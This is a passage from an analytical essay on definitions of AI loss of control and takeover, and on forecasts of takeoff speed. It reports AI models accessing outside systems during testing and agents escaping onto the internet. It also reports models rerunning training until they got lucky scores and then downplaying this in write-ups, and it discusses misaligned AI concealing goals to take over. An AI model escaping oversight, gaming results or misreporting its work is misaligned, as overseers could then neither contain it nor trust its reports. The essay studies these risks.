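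The dollar estimates also create a problem for the scheme. Stix and colleagues found persistence too hard to estimate separately, so they used the same figure for it as for severity, and both axes of their graph show the same measurement. A blackout that costs $50 billion and ends in a day therefore gets the same persistence score as a computer worm that does $50 billion of damage over ten years. The AI in the first imaginary case, which spreads everywhere and harms nobody, doesn't fit any category, because its cost would make it a deviation but people can't contain it.

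The bounded category is also very broad. It runs from $1.4 billion to just short of extinction, which Stix and colleagues value at $550 trillion, nearly 400,000 times as much. They expect later researchers to divide the category further.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows the total harm from an event while it is happening. An AI that copies itself to an outside server on Monday has done almost no damage, but by Friday it might have disabled a power grid. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control can develop gradually without people noticing, and that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse. Their categories are therefore more useful for describing scenarios and finished events than for deciding how to respond to a new one.

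For that decision it may be better to grade the warning signs, as Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) do in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Their scale borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. It runs from level 0, with no signs of trouble, to level 5, where control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. At level 1, researchers have seen behaviour such as deception or resistance to shutdown only in experiments. At level 2, such behaviour has begun to appear occasionally in deployed AI.

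The playbook also differs from most writing on takeover in that its scenarios don't require a misaligned AI. Stix and colleagues think an ordinary malfunction could also cause loss of control once people have given AI enough access to important systems. Even developers who had solved alignment would therefore have to guard against loss of control. Such a malfunction might kill many people without putting any AI in power.

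The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted a scenario as loss of control only if there was "no clear path to regaining control". In the playbook, Stix and colleagues asked whether this included cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty or loss. The 2026 wording clearly includes those cases, so this complaint is now out of date.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

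*The Loss of Control Playbook* grades the consequences of losing control but doesn't explain what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* criticizes much of the literature for this omission, arguing that it leaves people trying to solve an undefined problem. It defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, provided that the result is not inevitable. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner didn't control the result, because they couldn't win reliably.

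The paper distinguishes the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach it. An entity can be a person, a company or all of humanity, and an AI can be one too if it behaves as though it has goals. Being in control has four requirements. Suppose a town council wants safe drinking water:

1. **Setting and changing goals.** The council can decide what counts as safe and revise the standard when new evidence appears.
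2. **A working control loop.** Sensors measure the water, someone decides what to do about the readings, and pumps or valves carry out the decision.
3. **Requisite variety.** The water system can respond to everything that is likely to go wrong, such as burst pipes, floods and power cuts.
4. **Aligned goals.** The contractor who runs the pumps also wants safe water, and isn't just trying to spend as little as possible.

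AI could undermine any of these without gaining control itself. If a software fault made an AI give the council false readings, the council could no longer reliably keep the water safe, but the AI would not be running the town. One of the paper's own examples is a court swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI. These cases differ from takeover under most definitions, which require AI to gain what humans lose.

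People might also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. For example, a council doesn't need to understand or command every program in its water system to keep its water safe if it can detect bad water and switch to another supply.

The weakness of this account is its breadth. A council that can't keep its water clean because of a drought has also lost control, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* accepts that such losses have long existed. Used carelessly, the definition would make the problem of crying wolf worse. The paper recommends always specifying who has lost control and at what level. For example, the council might lose control of one pump and still deliver safe water.

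This also helps with cases that a simple yes or no describes badly. In Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, a benevolent superintelligence runs the world and protects people from one another. People might reliably achieve almost every goal they set, from curing diseases to choosing their own laws, but fail if they tried to replace the superintelligence. They would be in control at most levels but not at the highest, which is the level anyone who calls this a takeover has in mind.

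### An OpenAI model in outside systems

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) that the company responded by tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and started to rewrite its safety rules.

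On the goal-based account, the entity is OpenAI, and the system includes the model and the barriers around it. One of OpenAI's goals was presumably to test the model without letting it reach anyone else's computers. OpenAI didn't achieve that goal, so it lost control, but only over where one model could act during one set of tests. The company's response suggests that part of the problem was a lack of requisite variety, meaning that its barriers could not deal with everything the model might do. The model's goals may also have conflicted with its testers' goals, but the definition applies whether or not the model intended to get out.

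OpenAI still had control at higher levels, since it could pause training, change what its models had access to and decide what to do with this one. Clarke and Martin's definition of AI takeover requires AI systems to make the most consequential decisions about the future, and people at OpenAI were still making those decisions. A model that enters outside systems could in principle go on to seize power, but it would first have to do much more, including keeping people from stopping it.

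The answer also depends on whose control we mean. The owners of the outside systems presumably wanted to decide who could use them, and for a time they could not. They may have lost more control than OpenAI did, since they had not chosen to run the test.

Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on which official definition is used. It fits the Hawley–Blumenthal definition if the model went beyond the scope its testers intended, and it would also fit the EU's wording, read literally. It doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' standard, because OpenAI could restrict its models again without extreme cost. The disclosed facts include no death or injury, so they don't meet SB 53's injury test. Under the playbook's terms, the incident was a deviation unless it caused more than a billion dollars of undisclosed damage.

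This case is harder to place on the scale of warning signs because the distinction between levels 1 and 2 assumes that an experiment's effects stay within the experiment. The model was being tested, which suggests level 1, but it reached systems outside the test.

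## How takeoff speed is measured and forecast

### One trajectory under several definitions

By 2020, writers on AI risk had produced about a dozen definitions of takeoff. Most of them measure one of five things:

- **Clock time.** How long does AI take to get from one level of ability to another? Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all measured this, but between different levels.
- **Growth of output.** Does the world economy speed up gradually or all at once? Christiano's test measures this.
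- **Departure from trend.** Does AI improve about as fast as past progress suggests, or does it leap ahead?
- **AI's share of the economy.** How quickly does AI come to do a large part of the world's work? The researcher Tobias Baumann proposed this measure.
- **Spread.** Does one project leave the others behind, or do many advance together?

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. AI can do 20 percent of economic tasks in month 0 and all of them by month 24. By month 33 it is superintelligent, even in Bostrom's strong sense. World output grows by less than 10 percent a year until month 33, then doubles over the next 12 months.

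| | What the author looks at | What happens here | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vinge** | Length of the whole transition | Almost three years | Soft |
| **Yudkowsky in 2001** | Time to an AI beyond human level | Months or years, not weeks or hours | Slow |
| **Bostrom** | Time from human level to strong superintelligence | Nine months | Moderate |
| **Christiano** | Whether output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | It doesn't | Fast |

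All four authors could agree on every date and growth figure and still use four different labels. Vinge's label also depends on when the transition starts. It lasts nine months if counted from month 24, which is far too long for his hard takeoff and rather short for his soft one. Christiano's label is the clearest because an economy that grows by just under 10 percent a year gains at most 46 percent in four years, so there is no four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins.

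Under Christiano's definitions, neither a fast nor a slow takeoff has happened if world output never doubles within a single year, even if AI has become superintelligent.

### Trends, shares and spread

Katja Grace defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of AI progress well above what people would expect from the previous trend. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old pace. A *continuous* takeoff stays roughly in line with past progress.

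Whether the invented trajectory is continuous depends on the trend before it as well as on its dates. Suppose a new model appears in month 12 and raises the share of tasks that AI can do from 40 to 70 percent. If the share had been rising by 10 percentage points a year, this is three years of progress at once. If it had been doubling every year, the same gain would have taken about ten months, so the jump is small. With only a few years of data, both trends may fit, and the person judging continuity has to choose which one to extend.

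The same problem arises with historical trends. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a forecast that extended the eighteenth-century trend would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth. The industrial revolution could therefore count as a departure from trend, even though it was a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

A continuous takeoff need not be gradual, because a curve can rise a thousandfold in a week without a break. Some readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental" for this reason, but those words describe something different. Grace's idea is useful because it concerns surprise. People who watch the trend can prepare for a steep but continuous takeoff if they believe the trend and have time to act.

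Baumann wanted to avoid thresholds such as "human level", because AI will probably overtake people at some tasks long before others. He proposed measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises. If this share went from 2 percent in month 0 to 6 percent in month 33 and 55 percent in month 45, the rise would be very abrupt in calendar time.

Baumann also considered *economic time*, which runs faster when the economy grows faster. World output doubles between months 33 and 45, and at 3 percent growth a doubling takes about 23 years, so in economic time AI needed over two decades to go from 6 to 55 percent. Economic time may be a sensible measure of how many new factories and products people will have seen, but it is a poor guide to how long a parliament has to pass a law, since legislators don't work 23 times faster when output grows 23 times faster. Baumann's *political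 time*, which adjusts for the pace of social change, is closer to what a government would want to know, but it is much harder to measure.

None of these measures shows whether a takeoff is local. The table would be the same whether one company reached every milestone in the trajectory two years ahead of its nearest rival or 20 companies reached each one within a few weeks of one another. Sotala calls the first an *individual* takeoff and the second a *collective* takeoff.

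The engineer Eric Drexler thinks recursive self-improvement differs in degree from the way technology already helps people to make better technology. He expects AI to consist of many specialised services rather than one system that can do everything. The possibilities range from the whole world working on improving a system to a single system improving itself with hardly any outside help. AI research can move a long way towards the second extreme without anyone being able to say exactly when recursive self-improvement began.

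### Davidson's model

The 20 percent in the trajectory comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, the most detailed attempt at the time to forecast takeoff with numbers. The report distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. *Capability takeoff* is how quickly AI's abilities improve as it approaches and passes human level. *Impact takeoff* is how quickly AI's effects on the world grow, for example from adding $5 trillion a year to world output to making the economy grow about ten times faster than before.

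Capability takeoff can be faster or slower than impact takeoff. Regulators might keep a superintelligent AI out of most workplaces for decades, which would make impact takeoff slow. Or they might keep AI out of the economy, so that it has almost no effect until a misaligned system takes power, and its impact would then be more sudden than its progress in capability. Davidson thought impact was probably more important but harder to forecast, so his model mainly concerns capability.

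His takeoff runs from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. If people earned $30 trillion for cognitive work in 2020, for instance, AI that could do the parts that earned them $6 trillion would meet the 20 percent threshold. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adopt the AI within a year if they made it a priority. This is a measure of capability because it doesn't depend on whether companies actually adopt the AI.

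The model follows the effective compute that goes into training an AI, and works roughly as follows:

1. AI that can do every cognitive task needs a certain amount of effective compute. Davidson's middle estimate was 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020.
2. AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks needs less. His best guess was 10,000 times less.
3. Companies cross this gap by spending more, buying better chips and finding better algorithms.
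4. AI speeds up the crossing by doing part of the research on chips and algorithms. Davidson thought that AI at the 20 percent level would make this research at least 1.3 times as fast, and perhaps 1.8 times.

The length of takeoff then depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows fivefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes almost six years. At tenfold a year it takes four years, and at 100-fold it takes two. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and thought 100-fold was possible. In his simulations, help from AI shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

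He also gave his own probabilities, on the assumption that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff takes less than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only | Whole economy, if full automation needs about 100,000 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 year** | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| **3 years** | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| **10 years** | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The first two columns of figures describe the same expected future but count different tasks. Davidson thought AI would automate AI research before most other work. By the time it could do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than 20 percent of AI research, and progress would be faster. Measuring from 20 percent of AI research therefore means starting earlier, which makes the takeoff longer. This change halved, or nearly halved, his estimated probability of a three-year takeoff.

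Davidson estimated about a 15 percent chance that takeoff would take less than a year, even if progress stayed continuous.

The size of the gap matters a lot, but there was little evidence for it. Making a model three times as big, roughly the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's, takes about ten times as much compute. If chimpanzees could do hardly any human tasks, the gap might be closer to 10 than to 10,000. But machines have taken over more than 80 percent of the work people did in 1700, using methods that are far from able to do all of it. AI might likewise do 20 percent of tasks because it doesn't tire and has broad knowledge, and still be far from able to do the rest. The comparison with past automation seems to fit current AI better, because current AI learns from text and feedback and its abilities are very uneven by human standards.

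Davidson expected AI's impact to lag behind its capabilities if it was aligned. He guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but that companies would need about ten years to go from using it for 20 percent of tasks to using it for over 95 percent. He expected adoption to be slower because workers would resist, new technology always takes time to adopt, and people would be reluctant to hand over every decision.

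Davidson used several measures of output to gauge impact. One extends Christiano's test by comparing each doubling of world output with the one before. If successive doublings take 24 years, eight years, two years and one year, the ratios between them are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson called a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Between 1100 and 1913, the ratios were all between 2 and 3. In the invented trajectory, the second-to-last doubling must have taken more than seven years, so the ratio between it and the last one is above 7.

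Measures of economic growth can understate what AI is able to do. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited AI labour would raise output only about fourfold until someone built more machines or improved technology. He also accepted Kokotajlo's point that growth may come long after dangerous abilities.

Davidson's model is now more useful for its definitions than for its dates. With his settings, it predicted that AI would first be able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and an updated version gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

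### The AI Futures Model

That comparison comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December 2025 by the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. It replaces the percentage of tasks with a series of milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** An AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** An AI that can do all of the project's research, with judgement as good as its best human researcher's.
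- **Superintelligent AI Researcher.** An AI whose lead over the best human researcher is twice as large as that researcher's lead over the median one.
- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI.** An AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence.** An AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

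If the median professional scored 100 on some test of ability and the best human scored 150, superintelligence would start at 250. This is a much lower bar than Bostrom's, which requires an AI far beyond all of humanity combined. The starting point is also lower, since an Automated Coder might be bad at most jobs other than coding. A takeoff in this model could therefore both start and end earlier than under Bostrom's definition.

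The forecasters used *time horizons*, a measure from the evaluation group METR, to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the coding tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons, adjusting it because growth in computing power may slow down and AI may speed up its own development. They also adjusted it to bend upwards eventually, because at some point AI should be able to handle tasks of any length.

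After the Automated Coder, the main limit on progress is *research taste*, the skill of choosing what to work on, picking experiments and learning from them. A project with unlimited free coding can prepare experiments very quickly, but it has a limited number of computers to run them on. More coding therefore helps less and less, while better taste still helps because the project learns more from each experiment.

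As AI improves, its research taste improves, but useful ideas also become harder to find. Whether takeoff is fast then depends on which effect is stronger. If the improvement in taste is stronger, each doubling of the speed of research takes less time than the last, even without extra computers. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long instead, they take 13 years.

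The value of 0.7 comes from the group's earlier model, which was behind its scenario *AI 2027*, and 1.2 is the median in the new model. The forecasters changed their estimate mostly because they had revised how quickly they expected taste to improve. They remained very unsure. The doublings still got faster in 38 percent of their simulations, and in 17 percent of simulations they did so at least as sharply as in the old model. Simulated takeoffs are also faster than these calculations suggest, because projects in the model keep adding computers.

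Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own settings. It gave a 26 percent chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43 percent for under three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. He raised the three-year figure much more because these take longer to speed up than software does. He also thought that a project with vast amounts of AI labour would move to research that needs fewer experiments.

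The larger adjustment should make readers cautious about the model's precision, because seventeen percentage points came from Lifland's judgement about things outside the model. Kokotajlo trusted the model less for takeoff than for timelines, and he didn't expect much evidence to settle the question within a year. He also doubted the simulations' result that an early Automated Coder usually goes with a fast takeoff. He thought a late one might lead to an even faster takeoff, because the world would have built up so many computers by then.

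### The updates of 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the rapid growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year instead of three.

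The forecasters shortened their timelines but left their forecast of takeoff speed roughly unchanged. They also moved their dates for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything about a year and a half earlier. Both ends of the interval moved by similar amounts, so its length changed little.

Later in the year the group began to rely more on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers work because of AI. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and thought the Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. At that rate, the part above 1 would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19.

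The starting figure is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of at most 1.2, though METR suspected this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions, an uplift of 1.2 gives a wait of 33 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13. Staff at an AI company may well overestimate how much its product helps them, so the rate at which their estimates change is probably more informative than the estimates themselves.

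One of the group's changes did affect its forecasts of takeoff speed. In the earlier model, every improvement in algorithms took effect immediately. The forecasters now included the time a project needs to train a new model with the better algorithms, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. This is Ord's point about generation time. The group also said its forecasts assume that everyone goes as fast as the technology allows, with no deliberate pause, so the actual speed may differ a lot from the forecasts.

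### Efficiency or taste

Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden built a different model of the stage after AI has automated AI research. It covers only the software loop, the first of the three feedback loops described earlier, and assumes no growth in computing power. It mainly tracks efficiency, or how much less computing power AI needs each year to do equally well, whereas the AI Futures Model tracks research taste. Davidson and Houlden express improvements as a number of extra workers running in parallel.

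Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 AI researchers and enough computers for 100 experiments a week. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run 2,000 researchers. They may have more ideas, but they won't make twice as much progress if they still share 100 experiments a week. If the original 1,000 instead get better at choosing experiments, they will learn more from the same 100.

AI Futures Project argues for modeling taste rather than efficiency, because it expects taste to drive most of any software explosion. The laboratory example supports this, at least when computers are scarce. But researchers have measured efficiency for years, whereas nobody has a long record of AI's research taste. The forecasters had to rely on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tasks to estimate how taste would improve, and there is no strong reason to think taste will follow the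 same path.

Davidson and Houlden also count improvements in what AI can do with the same computing power, so the two models are more alike than their headline measures suggest. Both describe capability takeoff and can't show how soon a hospital or a steelworks will operate differently.

### AI's part in AI research

All these models assume that AI will take over AI research, and by late 2026 there was some direct evidence of how far that had gone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's own figure for its model Claude.

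IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of categories. One copy of Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy rated how much of it AI did, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It collaborated on or led over 90 percent, but did none of the work with full autonomy.

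Anthropic's measure is close to the version of Davidson's that counts only AI research. Its 26 percent is above the 20 percent at which his takeoff starts, but this doesn't show that his takeoff has begun, because he counted tasks that AI could fully automate, weighted by pay, while Anthropic counted work that AI leads under human supervision. Claude also did the rating. The change since February is more impressive than the level, because a consistent bias in Claude's ratings would affect both months.

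The share of research work that AI does is also different from how much AI speeds up research, and the feedback in these models depends on the speed-up. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

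Outsiders have found it hard to check such claims. METR examined Anthropic's records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had seen that evidence and still thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. A takeoff could therefore be under way inside a company while its own researchers disagree about whether it is.

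*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery without people. The group chose a training technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then took two models that had never seen the paper on that technique, gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and asked them to invent something that would beat an existing method.

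OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Owen and Bye accounted for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by luck, and their write-ups downplayed or omitted this. Newer models whose training data probably included the human technique did better, but still didn't match it.

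This evidence is most relevant to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, which requires AI to choose good ideas and carry them through. In October 2026, AI could not reliably do either in this test. The misleading write-ups are also a problem, because people who have to check every result can't work much faster than they can read. But the test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. A single test is also weak evidence about takeoff speed. In a hyperbolic takeoff, AI contributes very little to research until shortly before it contributes nearly everything, so a low score in one month is as consistent with a fast takeoff as with a slow one. Repeating the test every few months would be much more informative.

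It also does not conflict with Anthropic's figure. Much of a laboratory's work is writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and Claude could lead a quarter of that work without being able to invent a training method.

### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks is growing. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with easily checked answers, so they may make recursive self-improvement look closer than it is. When Kapoor and others had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

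Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but their main claim is that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. For example, AI may design new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulations. The researchers don't regard such delays as fixed, and want to find out which ones institutions could safely shorten.

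*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Both changed the world enormously, but only as fast as people could rebuild factories, offices and laws around them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures takeoff by the speed of physical technology, partly because people outside AI companies would notice it. By that measure, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison implies a takeoff over decades, or no takeoff at all.

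The argument is persuasive about hospitals, courts and schools, where people who can say no cause the delays. It is weaker for AI research itself, because an AI company needs no licence to let its model rewrite training code and can change its own procedures in a week. Davidson made the same distinction in 2023, when he expected AI's impact on AI research to keep up with its abilities while its impact on the wider economy lagged. The argument also assumes that institutions can keep saying no, but a misaligned AI might ignore their refusal.

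Kapoor and colleagues could therefore accept the invented trajectory up to month 33 and reject what follows. Suppose institutions slow the adoption of AI, and world output grows by 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent in the next four years instead of doubling in one. Output would then more than double over the four years without doubling in any single year. Bostrom would still call the takeoff moderate, since the machines reached each level in the same month as before. Christiano would now call it slow if a one-year doubling came later.

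## Whether a slower takeoff makes takeover less likely

If hospitals and offices take ten years to adopt AI, the economy may change slowly while a laboratory goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in a year. People would then have plenty of time to adjust to AI at work but very little to learn how to control a superintelligence. "Slow" can also mean that AI improves in small steps, or that the leading project finishes only slightly ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's view that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe could be right for some of these meanings and wrong for others.

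### Small steps and more time

One benefit of a slow takeoff is that people could use each AI to help make the next one safe. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a charitable reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning, gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. Its authors don't work for OpenAI and don't fully accept the argument. This approach depends more on small steps between models than on a long takeoff. If GPT-6 is only slightly more capable than GPT-5, most of what researchers know about GPT-5 will still apply. A ten-year takeoff with little progress for nine years and then one enormous jump would not help in the same way.

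Taking smaller steps also means taking more of them. Suppose it takes 20 steps to reach superintelligence, and each has a 2 percent chance of introducing a dangerous flaw that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such flaw is then about 33 percent. Taking 40 smaller steps lowers that total only if the risk of each step falls below about 1 percent. That seems likely while people can still check the work themselves, but less likely once AI is better at the work than they are. A reader of the essay objected that people would then be asking AI questions whose answers they don't know.

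Other benefits depend on how much calendar time a slower takeoff provides. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said he expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart training with a different design. Safety measures may also slow development. He thinks three months would be far too little time for alignment research, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did all of it. With a billion trustworthy human-level AIs thinking at 100 times human speed, he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough. So he mainly wants more time after AI can do alignment research well and before it becomes superintelligent.

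That stage might otherwise be very short. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, the summary of a talk, suggests that software progress could become ten times faster once AI can fully automate AI research. Five years of improvements would then take six months, possibly just as AI acquired extremely dangerous abilities. The talk also lists bottlenecks that might prevent this, such as the time needed to train new models, but doesn't present any of them as decisive.

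Governments need calendar time too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years, models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the biggest AI companies. A legislature could cope with fairly large jumps in ability if several years separated them, but smooth progress would not help it much if the whole takeoff lasted four months.

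### Warnings and what people do with them

A slow takeoff should give people more warning, because weak AI would misbehave before any AI was strong enough to take over. But the public may not hear the warnings right away. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents at OpenAI started escaping in May 2026 and quickly got onto the internet. The company did not disclose this until the end of July, and then only partly. Such a delay would hardly matter in a ten-year takeoff, but in a two-month takeoff the public would have heard about the first escape after superintelligence had arrived.

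Their post marks the first anniversary of a book of the same name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who posts as So8res. The book's central argument, which does not depend on takeoff speed, is that developers can safely learn from an AI's failures only while it is too weak to kill everyone. At some point they will build one that is strong enough, and it has to be safe already, because nobody would survive to correct the mistake. Even in a gradual takeoff, there is a first AI strong enough to kill everyone.

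Takeoff speed affects how worrying the risk of takeover is. If AI improves in small steps, the first system that could defeat humanity will closely resemble the one before it, which people will have had some practice with. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that a small improvement may be all an AI needs to become certain that it can hide its actions, in which case practice with the weaker system would mislead people about the stronger one.

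Kokotajlo has a similar worry about what he calls hidden failures. A misaligned AI that understands its situation might conceal its goals until it no longer needs to, and extra years of testing would not necessarily expose it. This worry assumes that AI becomes good at concealment before it reveals itself by accident. If its ability to deceive improves gradually, people should catch some clumsy attempts first. Whether that helps depends on how they respond, since punishing the attempts might only teach the AI to hide better, as Cotra warned.

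A long period without a disaster could also make people overconfident. If AI has avoided disaster only because it is still too weak to do much harm, that record is weak evidence that stronger systems will be safe, but it makes it easier to dismiss people who warn about them as alarmists. A slow takeoff would keep capabilities limited for longer, but other safeguards would be needed once AI is no longer too weak to do serious harm.

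Smaller accidents might even make matters worse. An AI that misled politicians or disabled part of a power grid could frighten people into acting, but it could also damage the institutions needed to respond.

### More projects and smaller leads

Bostrom and Christiano thought a slower takeoff would make it harder for one project to leave the others behind. For this argument, a takeoff is slow if it lasts much longer than the leader's head start. The argument applies mainly to takeover by a single AI or its owners, because many AIs could take over together.

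The same process gives people more projects to keep safe. Suppose each project has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of an AI that nobody else can stop. One project that finishes in a year creates a 1 percent risk, while twenty projects working for five years create a risk of about 63 percent if their failures are independent. This estimate depends on the assumption that nobody else can stop the AI. Christiano and Carlsmith both expected other people's AI to help contain a dangerous system, and if it usually could, having more projects would be much less of a problem. More projects would be a serious problem if attacking with AI turned out to be far easier than defending with it, or if the other projects' systems were misaligned too.

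A slower takeoff also gives people more time to become dependent on AI, as Christiano and Kulveit feared. This argument assumes that companies and governments adopt AI widely before takeoff ends, so it doesn't apply to a long takeoff that happens almost entirely inside laboratories. A reader of the essay on OpenAI's strategy concluded that short timelines might be safer, since homes and armies would have fewer robots if AI arrived soon. But an AI that people had not yet put in charge of anything could still acquire resources by hacking or persuasion.

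Kokotajlo thought that even a small lead might be enough for a takeover. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) attributes a more extreme version to what it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI automates AI research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow, so whoever automates it first wins. But as with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars, the gap in ability can grow while the gap in time stays the same, and rivals may be able to catch up by copying. In a slower takeoff, a lead of any given length gives less of an advantage, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

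### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

In 2020 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers at leading organisations for AI safety and governance. They invited 135 people and 75 answered. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, and to say how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. These were the average answers:

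| Scenario | Average probability |
|---|---|
| **One AI suddenly becomes superintelligent and takes over** | 16% |
| **Influence-seeking AIs turn on people (*What failure looks like*, part 2)** | 16% |
| **AIs pursue measurable goals until people lose influence (*What failure looks like*, part 1)** | 18% |
| **War or misuse of AI** | 26% |
| **Something else** | 25% |

Christiano's two gradual scenarios together got about twice as much probability as the sudden one, but the researchers may still have considered a sudden takeoff more dangerous. Suppose a researcher gives gradual progress an 80 percent chance and a sudden jump 20 percent, and expects catastrophe in 10 percent of gradual takeoffs but 20 percent of sudden ones. The chance of a gradual catastrophe is then 8 percent and of a sudden one 4 percent. This researcher would also say that a catastrophe was twice as likely to have been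 gradual, despite considering a sudden takeoff twice as dangerous.

Respondents' estimates varied widely around these averages, and most respondents were very unsure of their own. At least a few answers under "something else" described variations on the three takeover scenarios, so the table probably understates the estimates for those three. People who choose to work on AI risk may also judge it differently from other experts. The survey is good evidence that by 2020 researchers in the field no longer thought of AI catastrophe mainly as a sudden takeover by one machine, but it is poor evidence about what slowing a takeoff would achieve. Its respondents also had not seen any of the AI systems that now do research.

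### Short timelines with a slow takeoff

OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. This sounds odd, because hurrying towards AGI seems to leave less time for everything. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concedes that a slow takeoff after long timelines would be safer still. Its argument is that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, and it goes roughly as follows:

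1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
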